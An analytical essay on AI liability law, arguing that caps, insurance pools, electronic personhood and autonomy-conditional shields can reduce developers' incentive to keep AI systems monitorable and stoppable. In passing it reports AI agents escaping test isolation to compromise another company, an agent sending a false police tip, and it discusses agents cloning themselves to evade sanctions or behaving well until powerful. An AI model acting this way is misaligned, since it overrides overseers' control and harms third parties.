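# Liability shields and the incentive to build less controllable AI systems

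## How liability gives developers a reason to keep systems controllable

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. A driver who hits a pedestrian owes damages, and so does the maker of a heater that sets fire to a house. The same law covers companies that build artificial intelligence, but how it applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, is unsettled. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

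Some lawyers and legislators want AI developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, as any manufacturer would for its products. Others would make the AI system itself, an insurance pool or a compensation fund liable instead. Any of these might compensate victims adequately, but a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing an accident if someone else will bear the cost. For AI systems, much of that prevention consists of being able to monitor the system after release and stop it when it goes wrong.

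### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law has two aims, which *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes as steering providers towards safer products and compensating the victims of defective ones. The legal economist Steven Shavell considers the first aim more important. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), he points out that people can insure themselves against accidents, and that insurance delivers money far more cheaply than lawsuits do. Estimates put the administrative costs of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If nobody needed an incentive to be careful, it would be best to abolish liability and compensate victims through insurance. The case for liability therefore rests largely on deterrence.

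That conclusion matters for every proposal to move the debt away from developers. A fund that pays victims quickly and in full meets the aim of compensation, but it may still remove the main reason for having liability.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the standard example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions they took. Under negligence, whoever causes harm pays only if it resulted from their failure to take reasonable care.

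Shavell's model shows how each rule influences a company that cares only about money. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society's total cost is *x + p(x)h*, which is lowest at some level of care *x\**. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and all the harm, so its cost is the same sum and it chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of due care at *x\**, the company again chooses *x\**, because it would have to pay for the harm if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

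American courts have a rule of thumb for due care called the Learned Hand test, after the judge who proposed it. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that, under this test, a defendant is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the harm expected without it.

Strict liability requires a court to observe only the harm, while negligence requires it to determine the right level of care and what the company actually did. The two rules also differ in how they affect the amount of a risky activity, a difference that Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, brought into the economic analysis. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the activity. Shavell adds that the same problem arises wherever courts cannot easily include some behaviour in the standard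 of care, such as research and development. This is a serious problem for AI because the most valuable precaution may be a method of control that nobody has invented yet, and a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for failing to invent it.

Current law mixes strict liability and negligence. The United States has "strict" liability for defective products, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift towards negligence for defects of design and warning, where the victim must show a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning. Herbosch observes that courts usually class harmful AI outputs as design defects, so the approach closer to negligence applies to them. The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Its new product liability directive, in the text that Lexaris publishes, counts software as a product under no-fault liability and AI providers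 as manufacturers. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

Both systems already give some legal weight to control. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that robust safeguards and human oversight mechanisms are concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. In the EU, a recital to the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, notes that a manufacturer may be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates after sale. A company that has given up the means to update its product would struggle to provide those updates.

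### What controllability means

Controllability is how far a developer can still monitor, correct, restrict and shut down a system after release. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, ask for a system that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it is running, and that remains useful when nobody is doing so. They separate this from alignment, which means training a system to follow human preferences and safety rules. A system may behave well on average and still fail to stop when told to.

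Controllability in a product depends on features that somebody has to build and pay for. Monitoring means keeping logs of what the system does and having people or software check them in time to act. Staged release means starting with a small group of users and widening access only as the evidence supports it. Correction requires a way to update the system or return it to an earlier version, and restriction requires a way to limit the tools, accounts and networks it can reach. Shutdown requires an off-switch that works in the middle of a task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists off-switches, override protocols and logging infrastructure among the mechanisms that need research, along with new techniques for powerful systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them.

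These features depend on each other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the loop can fail at any point. An off-switch, for example, is of little use to a company that does not know its own system is the one to switch off. Sensing failed in this way in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how its models, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible until nearly a week later.

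Autonomy is different from controllability. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls a system autonomous if its developers or deployers have not entirely determined its behaviour in advance, and counts partly supervised systems among AI agents. Such a system may choose its own next step and still be controllable, meaning that someone can intervene. For example, an agent may plan a week of work by itself while its developer reads every action and can halt it within seconds. A simple program with fixed rules has almost no autonomy, but its author may be unable to recall copies running on strangers' computers. ISO/IEC accordingly treats controllability as important whatever the level of automation. The distinction matters legally because a rule that excuses a developer when "the system acted on its own" would excuse even a company that could not stop its system because it had chosen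 not to build the means to do so.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can release a system in one of two versions. Version C keeps its control features, which cost $10 million, and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $2 billion of harm to outsiders. Version U lacks those features and has a 3% chance of the same accident. The numbers are invented, and the versions are otherwise identical.

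The expected harm from C is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. The control features add $10 million, for a total cost of $30 million. U has an expected harm of $60 million and no added cost, so society is $30 million better off with C. A developer under full strict liability bears these same costs, so it chooses C.

Negligence leads to the same choice. The control features cost $10 million and prevent $40 million of expected harm, so leaving them out is negligent under the Learned Hand test. The developer of U must expect to pay $60 million. The developer of C has taken due care, so it pays only the $10 million for the features and owes nothing for the remaining accidents. But suppose the product would earn $15 million before these costs. Under negligence, the developer would release C and make $5 million, even though C costs society $30 million. Strict liability would keep the product off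 the market, which is the right result if its total benefit to society is $15 million.

Victims must also prove negligence, and Herbosch warns that the complexity and unpredictability of AI agents make carelessness and causation hard to establish. If victims of U could win only one case in ten, its expected liability would fall from $60 million to $6 million, and U would be cheaper than C. U becomes the cheaper system once victims win fewer than one case in six.

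Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but someone still has to trace the accident to its source, and a developer that drops monitoring may make its accidents harder to trace. If victims could always identify C as the cause of an accident but could identify U less than half the time, U would cost its developer under $30 million, and the developer would choose it even under strict liability. Shavell's general remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to raise the damages, so that those who pay only half the time pay double.

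Keeping a system controllable can cost too much. If the control features cost more than $40 million, U would be cheaper for society as well as for the developer, and full liability would lead the developer to choose it. It is also reasonable to worry about too much liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns of excessive caution where a technology is new and its risks uncertain. Herbosch notes that AI may bring society future benefits that developers cannot charge for today, so making them pay for all the harm could hold back useful systems. These are reasons to consider carefully how much developers should pay, but they do not show that a developer should pay the same whether or not it keeps control.

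Without any liability, C still costs the developer $10 million and U costs nothing, so U is $10 million cheaper. The expected harm remains, but other people now bear it.

A cap on damages lies between these extremes. Each dollar of the cap adds one cent to the expected cost of C, which has a 1% chance of an accident, and three cents to the expected cost of U, which has a 3% chance. Each dollar therefore gives C a two-cent advantage. Since C also has $10 million in control costs, it is cheaper than U only when the cap is above $500 million.

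| What the developer pays after an accident | Expected cost of C | Expected cost of U | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harm ($2 billion) | $30 million | $60 million | C, by $30 million |
| At most $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | C, by $10 million |
| At most $500 million | $15 million | $15 million | Neither |
| At most $200 million | $12 million | $6 million | U, by $6 million |
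| Nothing | $10 million | $0 | U, by $10 million |

The $500 million threshold is the cost of control divided by the reduction in the chance of an accident, so it would rise to $1 billion if the control features cost twice as much. It also applies where no statute sets a cap, because a developer with only $200 million in assets cannot pay more than that (the judgment-proof problem). Proposals for capped liability are therefore hard to judge without knowing where the cap would fall relative to the threshold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes one such proposal, favouring strict but limited liability for a narrow class of catastrophic AI accidents.

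### Shields that weaken the incentive and shields that reverse it

A liability shield is any legal rule that stops or caps a victim's claim against the party who could have prevented the harm. Three kinds matter most for AI. Legal personhood would make the AI system itself liable, so victims would claim against any assets it held. An insurance pool would pay victims out of premiums collected from many companies. A no-fault fund would pay them without proof that anyone was careless, often in exchange for their right to sue. A pool or fund is a shield only if it limits claims against the developer.

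A shield weakens the incentive to keep control when it reduces how much control saves the developer in expected liability. Under full liability, C saves $40 million compared with U ($20 million of expected damages against $60 million). A $1 billion cap halves that saving to $20 million, which still exceeds the $10 million cost of control. A $200 million cap cuts it to $4 million, so the developer drops the control features. With no liability the saving is zero, the lowest it can be under any cap that treats the two versions alike.

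A shield reverses the incentive when keeping control raises the developer's expected liability. An autonomy-conditional shield, which protects the developer only when the system acted on its own, or protects the developer more in that case, could have this effect. In the extreme case, courts would hold the developer of C fully liable and excuse the developer of U. C would then cost $30 million and U would cost nothing.

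In the table, U is sometimes cheaper even though no rule there reverses the incentive, so the developer's choice alone does not show whether a shield weakens the incentive or reverses it. A better test is to imagine that the control features were free. A developer would keep them under any cap above zero, because they would still reduce the damages it expects to pay, but it would discard them under the extreme autonomy-conditional shield to avoid $20 million of expected liability. Cheaper control technology or a subsidy can therefore repair a weakened incentive but would not correct a reversed one.

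### What else restrains developers

The damage a liability shield does depends on the developer's other reasons to avoid accidents. Herbosch mentions ethics and reputation. In the example, if an accident would cost the developer $300 million in lost business, that loss has the same effect as $300 million of damages, so any liability cap over $200 million is enough to keep C the cheaper version. A developer that expected to lose more than $500 million in business would choose C even with no liability. Under the extreme autonomy-conditional shield, the lost business would have to exceed $1.5 billion for the developer to choose C.

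AI companies seem to take the risk of a backlash seriously. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately rehearsed how to handle the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. But an incident can hurt a company's reputation only if people find out about it. When an Anthropic agent sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and tried to fill in US visa applications, the company didn't tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose known incidents of this kind immediately.

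Customers can also restrain developers. Shavell notes that if customers understood a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and the maker would have the right incentive without any liability. This works for harm to the customers themselves, but much less well for harm to strangers, such as a company hacked by someone else's agent. Still, a business that buys an AI agent may well want logs and an off-switch for its own protection. If buyers would pay $10 million more for C than for U, control would cost the developer nothing on balance, and it would do better with C even under a low cap.

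Regulation can act before anyone is harmed. Even without liability, C would be cheaper if a rule required the control features and the expected penalty for leaving them out was above $10 million. In Shavell's comparison, regulation works even on companies too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, while liability uses what victims know about how the harm happened and has administrative costs only when harm occurs.

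European politicians disagree over whether regulation can replace liability. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already provides a full rulebook. Parts of that act are not yet in force.

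Binding federal rules are scarcer in the United States. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow development and leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A developer can abandon a voluntary pledge when keeping it becomes expensive. Where pledges are the main alternative to lawsuits, a $200 million cap on liability is far more likely to lead a developer to choose version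 U than it would be under an enforced rule requiring the control features.

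## The case for making the system itself liable

The best-known proposal for machines to pay for their own damage is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary. The resolution could not change the law. Members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive, but the Commission never proposed a legal status for robots. Since then, legal scholars and AI researchers have worked out in more detail how a system could hold assets, face lawsuits and pay damages.

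### The European Parliament's six options

In paragraph 59, members listed six options for the Commission to study, starting with compulsory insurance. Producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy cover for the damage their robots might do, as car owners already must. Members said that motor insurance covers mistakes by people, while a robot scheme would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

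A compensation fund would supplement the insurance by paying the victims of uninsured robots. Members also wanted the Commission to consider limiting the liability of any manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into the fund or joined with others to buy insurance. Victims would have a dependable source of payment, and contributors would know the most they could lose. There might be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and contributors might pay once, when a robot went on sale, or throughout its life. Neither schedule would tie the contribution to how dangerous a particular robot was.

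A number in an EU register would link each robot to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could use the register to look up who had contributed to the fund and the limit of the fund's liability for property damage.

The last and most distant option was electronic personhood. "In the long run", at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply wherever a robot made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with other people. Members did not explain where an electronic person would get its money, but the other options suggest it would come from insurance and contributions by companies and owners.

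Limited liability for contributors is the clearest liability shield on this list, and it does not depend on personhood. But except in cases of property damage, Members did not want the law to reduce the type or amount of damages merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. A contributor's liability for a wrecked car might therefore be capped, while an injured person could still recover in full. The resolution leaves open who would pay the injured person once the fund and the insurance had run out.

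The annex, which sets out what the directive should contain, includes compulsory insurance and a fund for uninsured cases but leaves out limited liability and electronic personhood.

### Autonomy and control in the resolution

Parliament's position in paragraph 56 weighs mostly against excusing people as machines become more autonomous. Under that paragraph, a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy, its ability to learn and the length of its training. Members added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot. A developer would thus owe more for a more autonomous system, which is the opposite of how an autonomy-conditional shield would work.

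In the same paragraph, however, Members warned against confusing the skills a robot gets from training with those that depend strictly on its own self-learning. A developer could use this distinction to argue that it did not cause a harmful habit the robot acquired after release.

Members also considered it essential that humans control intelligent machines at all times. A model licence for designers, annexed to the resolution, asks them to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives, and to make a robot's decisions traceable. An annexed code of conduct describes reversibility, the ability of users to undo a robot's actions, as a necessary condition of controllability. But the code is voluntary, and paragraph 59 does not make limited liability conditional on any of these features. A company could therefore pay into the fund and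 have its liability capped without including a kill switch. Making the cap conditional on a kill switch would give the company a reason to include one, however low the cap.

Two definitions would matter if anyone revived the resolution. Members defined autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence", which comes close to treating an autonomous system as an uncontrolled one. They also expected a smart robot to have at least minor physical support, so the proposal would probably exclude software-only agents, which make up most of the agents now causing concern.

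### The responsibility gap

The main argument for personhood is that nobody may be to blame for some of the harm that autonomous systems do. Parliament argued that the existing rules work when a victim can trace a robot's act to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but a robot that learns from its own experience may do something that nobody foresaw. The product liability directive then in force also required the victim to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult if the robot was working properly when it left the factory and learned the harmful behaviour later.

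*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to autonomous agents. With an ordinary machine, people blame the operator if it worked as specified and the manufacturer if it did not. An autonomous agent may have no operator. Its makers may be scattered volunteers who did not know what it would be used for, or it may combine one company's base model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data. The paper's hardest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died, which leaves anyone it then harms with nobody to sue.

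An obvious remedy is to require every AI agent to have a human or company responsible for it. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Owners could argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, and some owners will die or hide behind anonymous shell companies.

The owner's defence that the harm was unforeseeable mainly affects negligence claims and matters much less under strict liability. Parliament itself accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. If the developer is known and has enough money, a legislature can therefore close the liability gap without creating a new legal person. The case for personhood is stronger when nobody can find an owner or developer, because the victim then has nobody to sue under strict liability.

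Maritime law offers a precedent for that situation. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. The comparison is weaker for software than for money, because a ship is valuable and hard to copy. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent under sanction might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as a failed business can reappear as a new company without its old debts.

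Personhood might also help victims when there are too many possible defendants. Someone harmed by an agent with parts from three companies may have to sue all three while each blames the others. A registered electronic person with its own assets or insurance would give the victim one defendant that could pay. This advantage is real, but it comes from the registration and the money rather than from personhood. A legislature could achieve much the same by letting the victim claim the full amount from any one of the three companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves.

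### A company as a container for software

It may be possible to give software most of the legal powers of a person without passing a new law. An American limited liability company (LLC) can buy a house or file a lawsuit. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, expects that almost any lawyer would deny that a robot can do either. But an LLC's founders have great freedom to decide how it makes decisions, and they could let software make them. An enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the output of an algorithm, as Bayern (2016) explains in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*.

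Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, which is what the law calls an LLC's owner.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment and any relevant intellectual property to the company.
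4. The founder leaves, so that the company has no members.

The software does not need to be intelligent, and could be a simple program that buys and sells computing time. The company would still be subject to regulation, and a state could still try to dissolve it, but no human would have the power to govern it from within.

The legal scholar Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Some statutes define an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer thinks legislatures plainly expected humans to be in charge. Bayern answers that a definition does not override the detailed rules on when a company ends, and that founders have other methods if a court disagrees. Two LLCs could own each other, or an LLC could have 1,000 scattered members, require 990 to agree to any change, and pay 20 in advance to vote no. Only one state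 would have to allow such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepts that Bayern has demonstrated the technique but is alarmed by it.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) says the company's first money might come from a programmer interested in the technical challenge or from customers hoping for a cheaper service. After that, its earnings would fund it. Bayern sets no minimum capital, but suggests that a state could require such a company to pay court judgments against it as a condition of staying in business. That rule would close a company that could not pay, but the victim would not receive the rest of the claim, and no one would lose an investment as an owner because the company has no owner.

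Under current law, a court could find the developer negligent for setting an unreasonably dangerous system in motion, and Bayern thinks this liability "probably stands" even if the developer sets up an LLC. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from claims over their own wrongdoing. Bayern notes that a selfish developer therefore has little reason to set one up.

Bayern therefore suggests that future LLC statutes might treat liability for what an electronic agent does as vicarious, meaning liability for someone else's wrong. The LLC would then shield the developer from the claim, which would give developers a reason to use one. The shield might even be autonomy-conditional. If a developer's staff were still supervising the software, a court could treat the harm as partly the developer's own act and allow the claim. A developer that had stopped supervising it would have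 a better argument that the electronic agent alone was responsible.

### The digital peculium

Leibo and colleagues base a different model on Roman law. A Roman slave could not own property but could manage a separate fund, called a *peculium*, and use it to do business on the master's behalf. The master was liable for this business only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium" for AI agents, similar to money in escrow. An agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

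The Roman cap had exceptions, which Leibo and colleagues do not discuss. A master who had ordered the deal owed the whole debt, and a master who had profited from it owed up to the amount of his gain. Without similar exceptions for AI, a company could tell its agent to take a large risk, or regularly withdraw the agent's profits, and still owe no more than the fund. The Roman fund was also meant for business dealings, in which a cautious merchant could refuse credit to a slave with a small *peculium*, but a stranger whose computer is damaged by an AI agent has no such choice.

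If the owner supplies the capital, the fund acts as a cap on damages. If the developer in the earlier example also owned the agent and owed nothing beyond the fund, it would choose the controllable version only if the fund exceeded $500 million. With insurance, the result would depend on whether the insurer charged more for the less controllable version.

An agent without an owner would have to rely on its own earnings. Leibo and colleagues favour registering such agents as legal persons, with sanctions such as deactivating their bank accounts when they are empty. An agent that lost its registration could no longer use the best base models or deal with businesses that followed the rules. These sanctions could remove a dangerous agent from the economy, but they would not compensate a victim who is still owed money once the account is empty.

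The proposal does not call for releasing the large AI developers from liability. Leibo and colleagues assume that other rules already hold the providers of base models to account, which they consider easier because these providers are few and well known. Their proposal covers the agents that other people build on those models. They also want the providers to act as gatekeepers by checking each agent's credentials and recording what it does. A provider could do this only if it controlled access to its model. Once it had published the model for anyone to download, it could not refuse service to an agent under sanction.

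### Companies owned by humans and run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the most detailed design, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. The paper begins with the problem of identifying which AI took a harmful action. In its example, a user asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Months later, investigators discover that some of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whose agent made the decision.

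An A-corp would be a company with human owners and AI managers. A human would register it and disclose who owns it. The owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed only to read network settings, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a national registry. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not escape liability by claiming the agent had exceeded its instructions. A court could take damages from the A-corp's assets.

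Arbel and colleagues want to hold AI agents themselves accountable, as well as the humans behind them. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who attacks someone. Walmart should perhaps pay if it could have prevented the attack, but the law also needs to deter the employee, who knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself. Likewise, the people who make and use an AI agent cannot predict or check everything it does, at least not without losing most of the benefit of using it.

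On this view, liability can deter an AI agent because the agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If an A-corp would lose its assets by causing harm, a capable agent will avoid the harm to protect its own plans. AI managers would also be careful about which agents they trusted with those assets, and A-corps with careless managers would go out of business. The argument requires only that an AI act as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it be conscious or fear punishment.

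Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This can show that a model takes a stated penalty into account, but it is weak evidence about agents that handle real money for months. An agent with one short task may also have no use for what its A-corp will own next year, so the threat of losing it may have little effect. Arbel and colleagues consider the danger that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. They reply that A-corps would at least lead AI agents to hold their resources where courts could see and confiscate them.

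The A-corp's assets would come from its human owners and its own business. If the assets ran out, the A-corp could no longer pay for computing power and would stop operating. By default, the owners would lose only what they had invested. Courts could pierce the corporate veil and make them pay more if the A-corp had too little capital, or if they had mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. The authors want courts to be quick to pierce the veil, but they do not say how much capital would be enough. They note that an owner might take all the assets out as dividends and close the company. They expect some businesses to refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, but acknowledge that this would not protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. For that and other reasons, they would eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through a registered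 A-corp.

Someone who negligently or intentionally created a harmful AI could not use the A-corp as a defence, and neither could an owner who had ordered the wrongful act. An A-corp would thus give victims an additional defendant, and they could still hold the developer liable if they proved fault.

Arbel and colleagues support limited liability for owners as a default, though they would be willing to change it. They support it partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and partly because making humans pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented "supplies no deterrence". This is a fair point about an agent that is already running, but what people can practicably prevent depends on what the developer built. The prospect of paying could influence whether the developer releases the agent or spends more on research into control. Shavell's argument implies that liability for negligence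 alone gives little incentive for such research.

A-corps could make AI agents more controllable in some respects. The limited permissions would restrict what each agent could do, and the digital signatures would record who had authorised it. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid liability by making accidents difficult to trace. Day to day, however, an AI manager would issue and withdraw the permissions, so the system would not by itself let a human stop an agent in the middle of a task.

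LoPucki wants to ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think that registration and public ownership would instead make A-corps a means of preventing crime. Their answer depends on making registration compulsory, because criminals would have little reason to register voluntarily.

### What legislatures have enacted

The closest precedents Arbel and colleagues identify are Wyoming and Tennessee statutes on decentralised autonomous organisations, which use software to carry out collective decisions. These statutes allow an algorithm to do much of the work of human managers, but they do not establish that a company can have no human members.

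Some LLC statutes provide for a company with no members, at least for a time. Virginia's covers an LLC that starts without members, and Bayern points out that it sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves. New York's normally dissolves an LLC without members but makes exceptions. A uniform act that several states have adopted lets an LLC go without members for 90 days. Bayern reads it as letting founders waive that limit, though he concedes that the lack of a restriction on doing so may be an oversight. These provisions suit ordinary events, such as a family company waiting for the children to take over after a parent's death.

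Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, look for similar openings in the company law of other countries, including England, Germany and Switzerland, but take no position on whether software should use them. A legislature could close such an opening by requiring every company to have a human owner behind it, which would still leave room for A-corps.

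## The case that electronic personhood would shield its makers

Electronic personhood would let a victim sue the machine, but critics think it would mainly benefit the companies that the victim would otherwise have sued. Gerhard Wagner, who teaches private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, makes this argument in *Robot Liability*, on Oxford Law Blogs. He accepts that a machine could be a legal person. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so he thinks the debate should be about how the new status would change the behaviour of the people who make and use the machine, not about whether software is intelligent or conscious.

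### Wagner's argument

In *Robot, Inc*, Wagner (2019) starts with who can prevent an accident. The driver of an ordinary car controls it, so it makes sense to hold the driver or owner liable. In a fleet of self-driving cars, every car runs the same algorithm, and the manufacturer determines how all of them behave. Wagner thinks this clearly makes the manufacturer the "cheapest cost avoider", the economists' term for the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. The manufacturer may even be the only party able to prevent accidents, so Wagner thinks liability should move from operators to manufacturers. Wagner notes that railways and motor vehicles also led to new liability rules, but expects digital technology to challenge the law more deeply.

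For the same reason, Wagner opposes strict liability for users, which the European Parliament had also considered. Users already owe damages if they carelessly misuse a robot or tamper with it, which is enough to deter them. Strict liability would make them pay for accidents that only the manufacturer could have prevented. They might recover the money by suing the manufacturer, but the second lawsuit would be a waste.

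Personhood would move liability even further from the manufacturer. Wagner expects an electronic person to protect the manufacturers and users behind it, much as a company protects its shareholders from its debts. Victims would bear any losses the robot could not pay for. Wagner considers this unacceptable because it "would destroy any incentives to take care".

This conclusion holds only if the robot's liability replaces the manufacturer's. Under the A-corp proposal, a victim could still sue a negligent developer, so Wagner's objection is much weaker against that design. It still has some force, because if the robot were strictly liable and its developer liable only for negligence, the developer would avoid liability whenever the victim could not prove negligence.

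A robot with no assets cannot pay damages, so the usual proposal is to require a fund or an insurance policy. Wagner compares the fund to the minimum capital that some countries require of companies, and thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient. Whoever put a robot on the market would have to buy cover up to a set amount. But manufacturers and users would be protected from any claim above that amount, and victims would bear the rest of the loss.

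Suppose that, in the earlier example, the law required $300 million of cover for a system whose accident would do $2 billion of harm. Victims of an accident would go without $1.7 billion. If the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $3 million for the controllable version C and $9 million for version U. C would also need its $10 million of control features, so the developer would pay $13 million for C and $9 million for U. The insured electronic person would therefore have the same effect as a $300 million cap on damages, even though the legislature had never voted for one.

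Wagner does not reject caps altogether. If there are good reasons to limit what manufacturers and users pay, legislators should debate those reasons and impose the cap directly. Legislators who have to choose a figure for the cap can compare it with the harm an accident might do and the cost of preventing one. They are less likely to do this if they think they are only setting a minimum for insurance.

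Wagner's preferred alternative, product liability, also has problems. The European directive in force when he wrote supposedly imposed strict liability, but courts assess whether a product is defective much as they assess negligence. Defects in algorithms are hard to define. Comparing an algorithm with a human driver is misleading, because algorithms avoid many accidents that people cause but also cause some that people would avoid. If courts instead compare algorithms with each other, every algorithm except the best counts as defective, and its manufacturer must pay for all the accidents it causes. Wagner doubts that fair competition could survive this. The replacement directive still requires a defect, although a court may presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Proponents of personhood can fairly reply that some victims will still lose their claims against manufacturers.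 Those lost claims are a reason to make manufacturers' liability stricter, but they support personhood only if the robot would have the money to pay.

### Systems that users assemble themselves

The argument so far applies to robots that users buy as closed products. Wagner makes an exception for robots that users assemble from separately sold hardware and software, or whose safety features they can alter. After an accident, the victim of such a robot would have to work out which component had failed before knowing whom to sue. Wagner considers this burden unacceptable and thinks electronic personhood would be appropriate here. The victim would claim from the robot's liability insurer, which would then have to identify the manufacturer, programmer or user responsible and recover the money from them.

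In this arrangement, the maker of the faulty component still pays in the end, so personhood helps the victim without shielding the maker. But this works only if the insurer is willing to sue. It may drop a claim that would cost more to prove than it would recover, and a developer whose mistakes are hard to trace would benefit.

Wagner advised legislators to concentrate on product liability until users were assembling their own systems on a significant scale. Users arguably do this already with AI agents, though not with cars. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its trained parameters (an open-weight model), retrain it, and connect it to other companies' tools. Wagner's exception covers the agents that Leibo and colleagues describe, which have parts from several companies and no obvious operator. It does not cover an agent that one company hosts and updates, because that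 company can change the behaviour of every copy.

### When an artificial person cannot pay

Arbel and colleagues would let courts pierce the corporate veil if an A-corp had too little capital. Given the record of veil-piercing, victims have little reason to count on this. The American company law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote in 1985 that veil-piercing, like lightning, was "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Owners who expect courts to pierce the veil only occasionally have little incentive to put more money into the company.

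Courts may be even more hesitant to hold those behind a new kind of legal person liable for its debts. The International Tin Council, through which governments tried to manage the world price of tin, became insolvent after the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors tried to make the member states pay, but the Council was legally separate from its members. The House of Lords, then the highest court in Britain, found no rule of English or international law that made the states liable. The states later settled for part of the debt without a court order. The creditors were mostly banks and metal brokers, which had at least chosen to deal with the Council.

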